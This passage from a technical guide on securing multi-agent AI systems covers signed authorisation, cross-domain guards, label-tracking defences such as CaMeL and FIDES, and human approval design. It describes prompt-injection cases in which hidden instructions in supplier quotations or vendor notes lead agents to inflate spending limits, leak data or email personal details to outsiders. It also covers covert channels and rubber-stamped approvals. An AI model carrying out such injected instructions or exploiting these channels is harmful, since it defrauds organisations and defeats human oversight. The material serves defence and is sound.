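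The request also passed the insurance application's own checks. All the checks worked correctly, and together they established that a member of the group had sent a complete and consistent request. But the insurance agent never received the original amount of EUR 120 in a form that the hospital agent couldn't rewrite.

An origin signature would let the insurance agent check that the EUR 120 limit came from the patient agent. The patient agent would sign the limit with a private key that only it holds, and the insurance agent could verify the signature with the public key. Neither the insurance agent nor the hospital agent could produce a valid signature from the patient agent for EUR 9,000.

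The insurance agent would also have to enforce attenuation, which means that the scope at each step must lie within the scope of the step before, or scope(i+1) ⊆ scope(i). Suppose the original limit is EUR 120 and the hospital agent attaches its own signed statement authorising EUR 9,000. Both signatures are genuine, so the insurance agent has to compare the amounts to enforce the original limit. A reduction to EUR 100 would pass, but the increase to EUR 9,000 fails. The comparison also depends on the origin signature, because without it the hospital agent might have changed the original limit undetected.

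Some existing designs have these properties. Macaroons, a type of access token from 2014, let each holder add restrictions. Donno and colleagues compared their system with six other designs for agents. Two of the six, the Agent Identity Protocol and the Agent Passport System, combine a signed origin with permissions that can only narrow over several handovers. Both are still drafts, and Donno and colleagues report that neither has had a security evaluation with A2A. Such designs also give companies more keys and policies to manage.

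An origin signature protects whatever limit the origin sets, even a wrong one. In this experiment, the patient agent wrote the authorisation, so the signature would prove only what the agent allowed, not what the patient wanted. That is one reason to require signed consent from a person for some payments. The experiment also used a fixed chain of four agents that knew one another in advance, which is an easier case than a supplier that brings in subcontractors during the work.

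The manufacturer should sign its EUR 50,000 purchasing limit for the pump housings with its own private key. If it used a key that its suppliers also held, any supplier could raise the limit.

### Signed results and delegation ancestry

The same techniques can show where a piece of work came from. An attested output is a result with a signed statement about its origin, such as which agent produced it, for which task and from which documents. Delegation ancestry is a signed record of every handover between the original principal and the agent now acting.

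An attested quotation would help in a dispute. If the supplier later denies having offered the housings at EUR 200 each, the manufacturer can produce a statement it couldn't have written itself. That is stronger evidence than the manufacturer's own log, which the supplier has no reason to trust. Ancestry would let the supplier confirm that the order falls within a limit set by the head of purchasing, and let the manufacturer see that a delivery date came from the foundry. Eon's engineers also found this kind of information lacking. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A didn't carry enough information about an answer's origin for a second person to check the answer.

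An attacker who controls the sales agent can make it sign a wrong account number. Even a statement that names the exact model and software doesn't show whether a hidden instruction in a document misled the model.

Ancestry also depends on each agent to report its handovers. If the sales agent gives the work to another agent without reporting it and signs the result itself, the record stops at the sales agent. Even a complete record doesn't show that the final action is what the principal asked for. Re-anchoring can check this inside one company, but an outside receiver often doesn't have the original request.

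Full ancestry also has a drawback, because the supplier can learn from it who approves the manufacturer's spending and which other vendors the manufacturer uses. The manufacturer could replace names with identifiers that only it can look up, as long as it is willing to answer questions when something goes wrong.

### Checks on the returned work

A signature does not show that a quotation is right, so the manufacturer has to check the quotation. The four checks below combine A2A's own rules with lessons from attacks on multi-agent systems. Nobody has tested them as a set.

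**Schema.** A schema lists a document's fixed fields and their types. The A2A Protocol specification requires software to check that a message is valid A2A, but a valid A2A artifact can contain any text. The manufacturer therefore needs its own schema for quotations, with fields for part number, quantity, unit price, currency and delivery date. A client can send a schema with its request. In the specification's example, a client asks for a list of IT tickets in a particular format and gets the list back inside a text field, so the client's code still has to read the list and check every entry.

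Some legitimate content won't fit the fields, such as a supplier's offer of a discount for ordering by Friday. The system should pass that note to a human buyer rather than let the purchasing agent act on it.

The specification recommends limiting the size of messages and files, the complexity of requests and how often a caller can send them. The manufacturer should add business limits, such as a range of acceptable prices and the EUR 50,000 ceiling. It should also set a time limit for paused tasks, because the protocol doesn't set one. An artifact may include a link to a file instead of the file, and the link could point to a machine inside the manufacturer's network, so the code that downloads files should accept only addresses on a permitted list.

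A value can fit the schema and the limits and still be false, so the manufacturer should confirm key facts with a source independent of the sender. It should decide beforehand which facts could cause serious harm if wrong and where it will confirm each one. The contract can confirm the price, and the engineering department's records can confirm the part number. A second agent at the supplier doesn't count as independent, and neither does an internal record that someone filled in from the supplier's email. This check matters most for convincing forgeries, which fooled even strong models when Wang and Mannby removed the obvious flaws.

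**Isolation from privileged tools.** The model that reads the supplier's artifact should not be able to spend money, edit supplier records or open the drawings. It should only pass on what it has read, as in Cheng and Tsao's split email assistant. Here it should do so by filling in the fields of the schema, and a separate agent should work from those fields.

### The supplier changes its bank details

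Suppose the housings have arrived and the manufacturer owes EUR 40,000. The sales agent writes that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. This may be true, an attacker may have taken over the sales agent, or the agent may be working normally but have believed a forged email. In all three cases, the message comes from the real sales agent with a valid login.

This is how the tier 3 checklist applies:

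| Check | Result for the new bank details |
|---|---|
| Is the Agent Card valid and signed with the key on file? | Yes |
| Is the credential on this request valid? | Yes |
| Is there a signed grant from the principal whose authority the request needs? | No. Nothing shows that the supplier's finance office approved the change. |
| Does the partner's list of permitted actions cover the request? | In part. The sales agent may propose a change to the supplier's details but can't make one. |
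| Does the content fit the schema? | Yes. The account number has the right length and check digits. |
| Is it within the limits? | No. The manufacturer's rules put a hold on any change of account while a payment is due. |
| Does an independent source confirm it? | Not yet. The supplier file shows the old account. |
| Can the model that read the message act on it? | No. It can only fill in a draft change. |

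A system that checked only the card, the credential and the format would have accepted the new account. Check digits catch typing errors, but an attacker's account number also has valid check digits.

The draft goes to an employee in finance, who calls the supplier on a phone number that was on file before the message arrived. A phone number from the message or the Agent Card would be useless, because whoever gave the false account number could have given a false phone number too. The employee asks for someone authorised to change the supplier's bank details and has that person read out the new account number without hearing it from the employee first.

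If the supplier confirms the change, the employee updates the supplier file, and the payment agent takes the account number from that file. If the supplier knows nothing about the change, the manufacturer pays into the old account, tells the supplier that its agent has sent false details, and suspends the connection until the supplier finds out why. The call takes a few minutes, which is acceptable because suppliers rarely change banks. Calling about every new delivery date would take too much time. The manufacturer can instead hold each new date as a draft and compare it with its production schedule.

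## Checks between security domains

Nobody can take back a dimension once it has left the restricted network, so tier 4 checks have to cover both outgoing and incoming information.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a guide to connecting networks of different sensitivity, calls the more trusted network the high side and the less trusted one the low side. Data moving from low to high can carry malicious content that threatens the high side's integrity, while data moving the other way can disclose secrets. An attacker can also combine the two by sending in content that causes a leak. For example, a hidden instruction in the supplier's quotation could make the drawings agent leak a dimension in its next reply.

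### Two rules that conflict

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the classical secrecy rule in the early 1970s at MITRE, a US research organisation, for Air Force computers that held files at several classification levels. Under this rule, known as Bell-LaPadula, a program may not read data above its own level ("no reading up") or write data to a lower level ("no writing down"). The ban on writing down stops a program with access to secrets from copying them into a public file.

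Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rule a few years later to protect integrity. Under his version, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. *SPA* (2026), a security design for AI agents, draws on both rules. It stops sensitive data from reaching unauthorised destinations and untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs.

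Suppose there are only two labels, high for the drawings agent and low for the purchasing agent:

| Message | Bell-LaPadula | Biba | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent asks whether a part fits | Allowed | Blocked, because less trusted text would reach a more trusted agent | Blocked |
| The drawings agent answers | Blocked, because secret data would move down | Allowed | Blocked |

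Each rule permits half of the conversation, and together they permit none of it.

Separate labels for secrecy and integrity help a little. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels data as public (L) or secret (H), and as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Data may flow from L to H and from T to U, but not the other way. The drawings agent is (T, H). The purchasing agent is (U, L), because it has read the supplier's quotation. Neither agent can therefore send data to the other. An agent that reads no outside text would be (T, L) and could ask the question, but the answer would still be secret and could not be sent back.

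Useful work therefore needs a controlled exception. When the exception lowers a secrecy label, it is called declassification. *Flowsh* (2026), a label-tracking system, describes a strict form called robust declassification, which lets data go to an unauthorised reader only if no attacker could have influenced the release. A request prompted by the supplier's quotation fails that test. It makes more sense for the owner of the drawings to decide in advance which answers may leave, so that nothing in a quotation can change the decision.

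### How a cross-domain guard works

A cross-domain guard sits between two networks, blocks everything by default and passes only messages that satisfy a written policy. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* describes the main controls:

1. **Fixed format.** The guard compares each message with a schema. One field gives the message's classification, and the guard checks that the destination may receive it.
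2. **Content filtering.** Filters look for malicious content on the way in and sensitive content on the way out.
3. **Rebuilding.** The guard takes a file apart, drops whatever doesn't belong to the file type and builds a clean copy.
4. **One-way transfer.** A data diode is hardware that lets data through in one direction only. A two-way connection needs two separate paths, each with its own filters.
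5. **Human review.** Someone who knows the material approves its release to the lower level.

These controls exist in real products. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) lists human review among the features of its X-ARBITOR guard. The guard also lets staff add a filter for a new message type by writing a schema rather than changing its code.

Complex data is harder to verify than simple data, so the Australian guide recommends allowing few data types. This is a good reason not to let two language models chat freely across the boundary. Human review doesn't solve the problem, because people are poor at spotting hidden content without technical help and get worse as messages become longer or more frequent. The guide also warns that guards are expensive and suggests asking first whether the connection is necessary. If the manufacturer asks about drawings only twice a month, an engineer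 on the restricted network could answer by hand.

### Label tracking in CaMeL and FIDES

A guard inspects a message at the boundary but can't determine which documents an agent used to write it. Label tracking addresses this by labeling data when an agent reads it and copying the labels to anything derived from that data.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines label tracking with two separate models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

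1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted document, a quarantined model without tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

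A hidden instruction in the quotation might change the price the quarantined model extracts, but it can't add a payment to the plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack software. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completes 67 percent of the benchmark's tasks.

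FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model see trusted tool results as it works. The conversation gets the most restrictive label of anything the model has read. If a new result would make that label stricter, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it.

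Code then applies two policies. Only trusted information may lead to a consequential action, and everyone who receives data must have permission to read it. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The last four columns show completed tasks when there was no attack.

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
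|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks, and hiding data in variables let the agent do some of the work that the checks would otherwise have blocked. Even so, FIDES completed an average of 50 percent of tasks across the four settings, compared with 84 percent for the unprotected agent. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion of travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent.

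The zero is less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used. A company has to work out for itself which fields an attacker can reach. FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, which would be very useful in tier 4, but the tests did not cover this feature.

CaMeL has a successor for groups of agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that CaMeL's protection can fail between agents even when each agent runs it. In their demonstration, an orchestrator put text from a database into its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message, including a hidden instruction, as its user's request and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. This is the laundering that Triedman and colleagues described.

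Multi-CaMeL, a version of CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The instruction must not depend on any tool's output. The variables carry everything that came from a tool. They keep their labels, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read them. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no defence, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL.

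On a benchmark of industrial asset management, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. With the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85, so these defences seem to reduce task completion less as models improve. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any policies on who may read what, so the results show protection against hijacked plans but not against leaks. Multi-CaMeL also assumes that each agent takes requests from only one other agent, but a drawings agent would probably serve several departments.

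Nikolaou and colleagues also extend CaMeL, by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. If a plan would send a drawing to the supplier, the manufacturer could use such a check to reject it before any agent opens the drawing.

### ATrust and the trust it assumes

CaMeL's plan is fixed before the agent sees any data, so the agent can get stuck when a document calls for a step that isn't in the plan. Zhang and Lu (2026) try to avoid this in *ATrust* by widening the set of trusted information as the task proceeds. At first, the set contains only the user's request. A small, specially trained model then splits each tool result into segments and marks each one as related or unrelated to the task. Related segments join the trusted set and help the model judge the next result.

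Zhang and Lu compared ATrust with CaMeL on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer tasks in which outside text often contains instructions that the agent really needs. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
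| None | 70.9% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 33.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ATrust | 79.1% | 1.2% | 63.3% | 4.4% |

CaMeL's score of 33.9 percent on AgentDojo is about half the figure that Tallam and Miller give. Differences in the model and set-up could explain the gap, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL works well only if the tool descriptions specify the format of each tool's output. Such differences are less likely to explain the result on AgentDyn, where CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the five models tested.

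ATrust is vulnerable because an attacker can try to influence how its model sorts the segments. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, the share of successful attacks rose from 3.6 to 12.1 percent when Zhang and Lu added a sentence to the attack text claiming that the sources were "all trusted and useful".

The designs also rely on different assumptions. CaMeL and FIDES need an honest user request and correct labels. ATrust doesn't need labels, but it assumes that the user and the companies running the outside services are benign, and that text related to the task can be trusted. That last assumption fails for tier 4, because a false measurement from the supplier would still be related to whether the housing fits. The secret drawing is related too, and ATrust has no rule about who may read it. ATrust could help the purchasing agent with its ordinary work, but the drawings need labels and a guard.

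### How much an answer can carry

An answer in a permitted format can still carry hidden information. If the sender can choose among N different answers, one answer can carry at most log₂ N bits. Costa and colleagues rank types of answer by this capacity, so a policy can allow a yes or no from a source whose free text it would block. The table applies the formula to answers that the drawings agent might give.

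| Answer | Possible answers | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or an error | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One dimension up to a metre, to the nearest 0.01 mm | 100,000 | 16.6 bits |
| Ten part numbers in any order | 3,628,800 | 21.8 bits |
| 200 characters of free text | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 bits |

In theory, 200 characters could hold 79 dimensions. Ordinary English carries far less information per character, but a compromised agent could still hide several numbers in its choice of words and punctuation. Fixed fields can leak too, since a list of ten genuine part numbers passes any format check but can encode a whole dimension in its order. The guard can prevent this by sorting the list when it rebuilds the message. For complex data, though, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* warns that a guard can only reduce the capacity of hidden channels, because there are too many ways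 to hide data.

Short answers can reveal a secret if someone asks enough questions. Someone who asks whether a bore is wider than 500 mm, then 250 or 750 mm, and keeps halving the range can find its width to the nearest 0.01 mm in 17 questions. Tallam and Miller add that errors, response times and the number of times a program repeats a step can all reveal secrets. FIDES doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that an attacker can make such leaks efficient.

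Refusals can also leak information. The checker in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) therefore returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", without a reason. Each answer still reveals up to one bit, so the system also has to limit the number of attempts.

The number of bits disclosed doesn't measure harm, because a yes to "Is this pump for a submarine?" could do more damage than a page about the pump's paint.

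### Does the part fit?

Suppose the supplier offers a housing from its catalogue and lists five measurements. To find out whether the housing fits, the purchasing agent can send the measurements to be checked where the drawing is kept, so the drawing doesn't have to move.

On the restricted network, ordinary code compares the measurements with the drawing's tolerances and returns either "fits" or "not confirmed". It returns "not confirmed" for a poor fit, a missing drawing or a technical error, so only two answers are possible. The drawings agent may help find the right drawing, but it doesn't write the reply.

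The tier 4 checklist combines the guard's controls with labels and limits on capacity. Nobody has tested it as a set.

| Check | Measurements going in | Answer coming out |
|---|---|---|
| Does a rule allow this message? | Purchasing may ask whether a part fits | The head of engineering has cleared these two answers for release |
| Is the format fixed? | A drawing number and five numbers in millimetres | "Fits" or "not confirmed" |
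| Does the content pass? | Each number is in a plausible range | The label names purchasing as a permitted reader |
| Does the guard rebuild the message? | Yes, with numbers rounded to 0.01 mm | Yes, and it sends the answer at a set time |
| Is the path one-way? | Inward only | Outward only |
| Does a person need to review it? | Only if a filter rejects it | Only if it is anything but the two cleared answers |
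| Is there a limit? | Three questions per drawing, whoever asks | One answer per question |
| Do both networks keep a record? | Yes | Yes |

The supplier's text can influence the five numbers but not the kind of answer that comes back. Asking whether a part fits is also safer than asking whether a bore is wider than a given value. If the tolerance is 0.05 mm either way, someone who knows only that a dimension is under a metre might need up to 10,000 guesses to get a "fits".

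But anyone who knows the supplier's measurements can infer from a single "fits" that each dimension with that tolerance is within 0.05 mm of the supplier's figure. The supplier doesn't need to see the answer. If the manufacturer orders the catalogue housing, the supplier can infer that the controlled part has nearly the same dimensions. No guard can prevent this inference, so the head of engineering has to consider it before clearing the answer for release. If export rules forbid it, the manufacturer has to buy from a supplier that is allowed to see the drawing.

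## When a human must approve, and what the approval must cover

The head of engineering can approve two fixed answers for release in advance because they never change. Most actions with serious consequences are less predictable. For example, nobody can judge a payment without knowing the amount and the recipient, so a person has to decide whether to approve it once the agent has proposed it.

### Which actions need a person

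The table of tiers and consequences shows which combinations need an approval. In general, a person should approve an action if:

- nobody can undo it, such as deleting the only copy of the order records
- it costs more than a set limit, such as a large payment
- it commits the company to something outside, such as new contract terms with the supplier
- it moves information into another security domain, unless the owner has already cleared that information
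- it changes what an agent is allowed to do.

Changes to permissions are easy to overlook because they have no immediate effect. If the purchasing agent could raise its own spending limit to EUR 100,000, it could place a large order a week later without human approval.

In their joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies similarly want a person to approve every high-impact action beforehand. They recommend checkpoints wherever an error would do serious harm, such as system resets, data leaving the network and the deletion of critical records. Under the guidance, agents may not change their own privileges, and they may delegate without approval only if the grant has an expiry time and the system records the chain of grants.

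The agencies leave the decision about which actions need approval to the system's designers or operators, never to the agent. This makes sense because an attacker who can talk an agent into making a payment could probably also persuade it that the payment is routine.

Requests to delete logs go into quarantine until a person reviews them. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it, which destroys the evidence.

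The agencies accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is weak evidence if they run on the same model or read the same forged document, so a company should not treat it as a substitute for a person's approval.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken strictly, this would bar the payment agent from handling the EUR 40,000. A company that uses agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks has even more reason to follow the rules on approval. The guidance sets no amounts, so each company has to choose its own limits.

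### What a valid approval contains

A reviewer can genuinely approve a request without approving everything the action does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

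A valid approval therefore has to identify one exact action, and the reviewer needs to see where its contents came from. For the payment to the housing supplier, it might look like this:

| Part of the approval | In the example | Where the approval screen gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay one invoice, once | The call that the payment tool is holding |
| Object | The supplier's invoice for 200 pump housings | Finance's invoice record |
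| Amount | EUR 40,000 | The held call, compared with the order |
| Recipient | The supplier's account | The held call, compared with the supplier file |
| Version | The order as the head of purchasing approved it | The order system |
| Expiry | Friday at 17:00 | Finance's approval rules |

The version can be a hash of the order. If anyone changes the quantity after the approval, the hash no longer matches and the payment tool rejects the payment. The tool also marks the approval as used, so the payment agent can't pay the same invoice twice.

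None of the information a person uses to approve an action should come from the agent's own summary, because a compromised agent can write a reassuring one. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that attackers had manipulated, and fewer than one in ten noticed the deception.

Reviewers need to know what an action will do, and showing them the raw command isn't enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an approval prompt to run a script called setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

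Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact pending call, as trusted software recorded it. A statement above the buttons connects the call with its history. In the invoice case, the statement is that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind the statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the restriction.

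They tested this screen and three simpler ones on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
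| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all, and the benefit of rearranging them is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

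Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. In a separate test with two small language models, Hossain and colleagues let their recording software block actions by itself. Blocking reduced the number of attacks in which the agents carried out unsafe actions from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. It seems best to have software block whatever it can recognise as forbidden and have the reviewer decide only the cases that need judgement.

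### Whose person approves when two organisations are involved

The joint guidance doesn't cover approvals between organisations. A reasonable rule is that each organisation needs one of its own people to approve whatever it gives up or commits to. The manufacturer's head of purchasing approves its EUR 40,000 order, and someone at the supplier approves the promise to deliver 200 housings at that price.

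Some actions, such as a change to the supplier's bank details, need approval from a person at each company. If the supplier's agent reports that the manufacturer's buyer has approved such an action, the manufacturer should check its own records for the approval.

Signed mandates are one way to record a user's consent so that the other party can check it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has a checkout mandate for what the user is buying and a payment mandate for how the user pays. Either can be open or closed. An open mandate records the user's limits before the agent has found a specific purchase. A closed mandate authorises one finalised purchase, and the closed payment mandate states the exact amount.

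If the user is present, the user sees the finished checkout and approves it directly. If not, the process works like this:

1. The user signs open mandates that set the limits. According to Eco, a vendor that explains version 0.2 of the protocol, these can include permitted merchants and payees, a budget, a range of amounts and a range of dates.
2. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so that others can check which agent may use them.
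3. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs closed mandates with its own key.
4. The companies that verify the payment receive the closed mandates. As AP2 specifies, they always get closed mandates, whether or not the user was present.
5. The merchant's payment processor accepts or rejects the payment and returns a signed receipt.

The head of purchasing could use an open mandate to give the purchasing agent its standing permission of up to EUR 50,000. The agent could then sign a closed mandate for the EUR 40,000 order. Together, the mandates would show that a person set the limits and that the agent chose this purchase, but not that a person saw it beforehand. If company policy requires a person to look at each large order, the agent's signature isn't enough.

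Whoever checks the payment also has to compare the closed mandate with the limits the user signed. Otherwise a compromised agent could sign for a larger amount, much as the hospital agent changed EUR 120 to EUR 9,000. Eco reports that the specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, which limits how long a stolen key is useful.

AP2 is built around merchants, payment networks and processors, so it fits a purchase at an online checkout better than an invoice the manufacturer pays by bank transfer. The manufacturer could still use the same arrangement of signed limits, a signed transaction and a signed receipt.

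### Message, authorisation and action

An approval protects the company only if the tool checks it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, separated three things that people often confuse when one agent passes on another's approval:

- Delivery determines which agents can send messages to which others.
- Authorisation determines which people or credential holders can jointly approve an action.
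- Execution determines which agents can request the action from a tool, and whether the tool checks the approval first.

The paper's example is a USD 100 expense claim that nobody has approved. An agent can deliver a message saying the claim has been approved, even if it has no right to approve the claim itself. The agent that receives the message can request the payment, but the payment tool may reject the request.

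The tool gate accepts a proof of approval only if all three parts of this check succeed:

Valid(proof) = Bound ∧ Fresh ∧ (Q ⊆ S for some permitted group Q)

"Bound" means that the signatures cover this claim, action, object, value, version and scope. "Fresh" means that the proof is within its time limit. S is the set of people whose signatures the tool has verified, and Q is a group that the policy allows to approve the action. Two signatures from the same person count as one.

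For each test, Zhu and colleagues made two versions of a task. The acting agent saw the same claim in both, but the claim was true in one and false in the other. They recorded whether the model requested the protected action and, separately, whether the tool carried it out.

In one experiment, the claim was false and the proof was invalid. Each of four models faced 240 such cases.

| Model | Requested the protected action | Tool carried it out |
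|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The design guarantees the zeros in the last column, because the gate rejects every invalid proof and the agents had no way around it. They don't show that the gate would withstand an attack on its software. The difference between the models is the useful result, because a company that tested only GPT-5.4 or Claude might think it didn't need the gate, and then switch to a cheaper model that requests the action half the time.

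The gate blocked 257 requests. After each refusal, the agent received the true state of the case, and every time it chose a safe next step, such as asking for confirmation. An agent can therefore continue sensibly after a refusal if it gets correct information, but this result doesn't show that it would have found the error by itself.

The other experiments tested delivery and signatures. Changing a message's route made no large difference as long as its final wording stayed the same. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, the effect of the route varied by model. With the same change of route, the share of false claims that led to a completed action fell by 33.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and rose by 6.7 for Llama.

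A signed delegation made Claude 33 to 42 points more likely to request an action on a false claim, and it raised requests on true claims by a similar amount. The signature couldn't have helped the model distinguish true claims from false ones, because the model saw the same information in both cases. This is a good reason to let the tool check signatures and to look up the facts separately.

A valid proof can also support a false claim. In another test, attackers controlled enough signers to satisfy the policy, and Llama requested the action every time. The gate let every request through because the signatures were genuine. When the attackers controlled too few signers, Llama never requested the action, so the gate had nothing to block.

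That test covers only Llama, because Claude and Nemotron failed a preliminary test of their behaviour, although their output was in the right format. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the preliminary test could exclude cautious models. Llama showed restraint in this set-up, but in another experiment it acted on 98.3 percent of false, unsigned claims. All the tasks were artificial. Zhu and colleagues also tried to test delivery, authorisation and execution together, but discarded the results because intermediate agents had forwarded messages in the wrong format.

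### How many people must sign

The authority cut is the smallest number of signers whose compromise can produce a valid approval of a false claim. Zhu and colleagues write it as κ(x) = min |Q|, the size of the smallest group Q that may approve action x. The cut is one if the head of purchasing alone can approve an order, and two if any two of three managers must sign.

Suppose each signer independently has a 1 percent chance of being under an attacker's control. A rule with one named signer then fails 1 percent of the time. A two-of-three rule fails if exactly two signers are compromised or all three are:

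3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%

The next table compares four rules. Its last column assumes that each signer is also away 10 percent of the time. Both percentages are made up to show the trade-off.

| Rule | Authority cut | Chance that attackers control enough signers | Chance that enough signers are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named signer | 1 | 1% | 90% |
| Any one of three | 1 | 2.97% | 99.9% |
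| Two named signers | 2 | 0.01% | 81% |
| Any two of three | 2 | 0.03% | 97.2% |

Approval rules with the same cut can carry different risks. Letting any one of three managers approve has the same cut as requiring a single named signer, but is almost three times as risky because an attacker has three people to choose from. Requiring two of the three to approve is a good compromise for large payments, since it is much safer than one signer and still works when one manager is on holiday.

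The gain can disappear if the signers share a weakness. If all three managers keep their signing keys in the same password manager that has a 1 percent chance of being broken into, the two-of-three rule fails at least 1 percent of the time. Even a 0.1 percent chance of a shared failure raises the rule's failure rate from 0.03 to about 0.13 percent.

Attackers may not need any keys, because three honest managers who read the same forged delivery note may all approve the payment. The authority cut doesn't measure this risk because it assumes honest signers never approve unsupported claims.

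Separation of duties helps if each person checks something different. For the pump housings, the head of purchasing can confirm the order, the warehouse manager can confirm that 200 housings arrived, and finance can confirm the bank account. Anyone who forged a delivery note would then have to deceive the warehouse manager, who can count the housings. The joint guidance recommends a similar division among agents, with separate roles for coordinating, reading and acting.

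### Do people read what they approve?

A serious objection to human approval is that people click "approve" without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 percent.

Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Better evidence comes from experiments that include requests people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50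 or more prompts.

Anthropic was arguing for its automated reviewer, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a real database. But the difference is too large to ignore, and the decline during a session is what we would expect from fatigue.

People did better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through 40.3 percent of the actions that went too far. Some of these were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people in this group allowed. Only 7 let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling.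 People in this group spent about eight seconds on each decision.

Bad requests were common in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, whereas Anthropic's testers faced only one. Rarity may explain part of the difference in detection rates, though the participants, tasks and screens also differed. Bad requests would probably be rare in a real company too, so the lower detection rate is more prudent to plan around.

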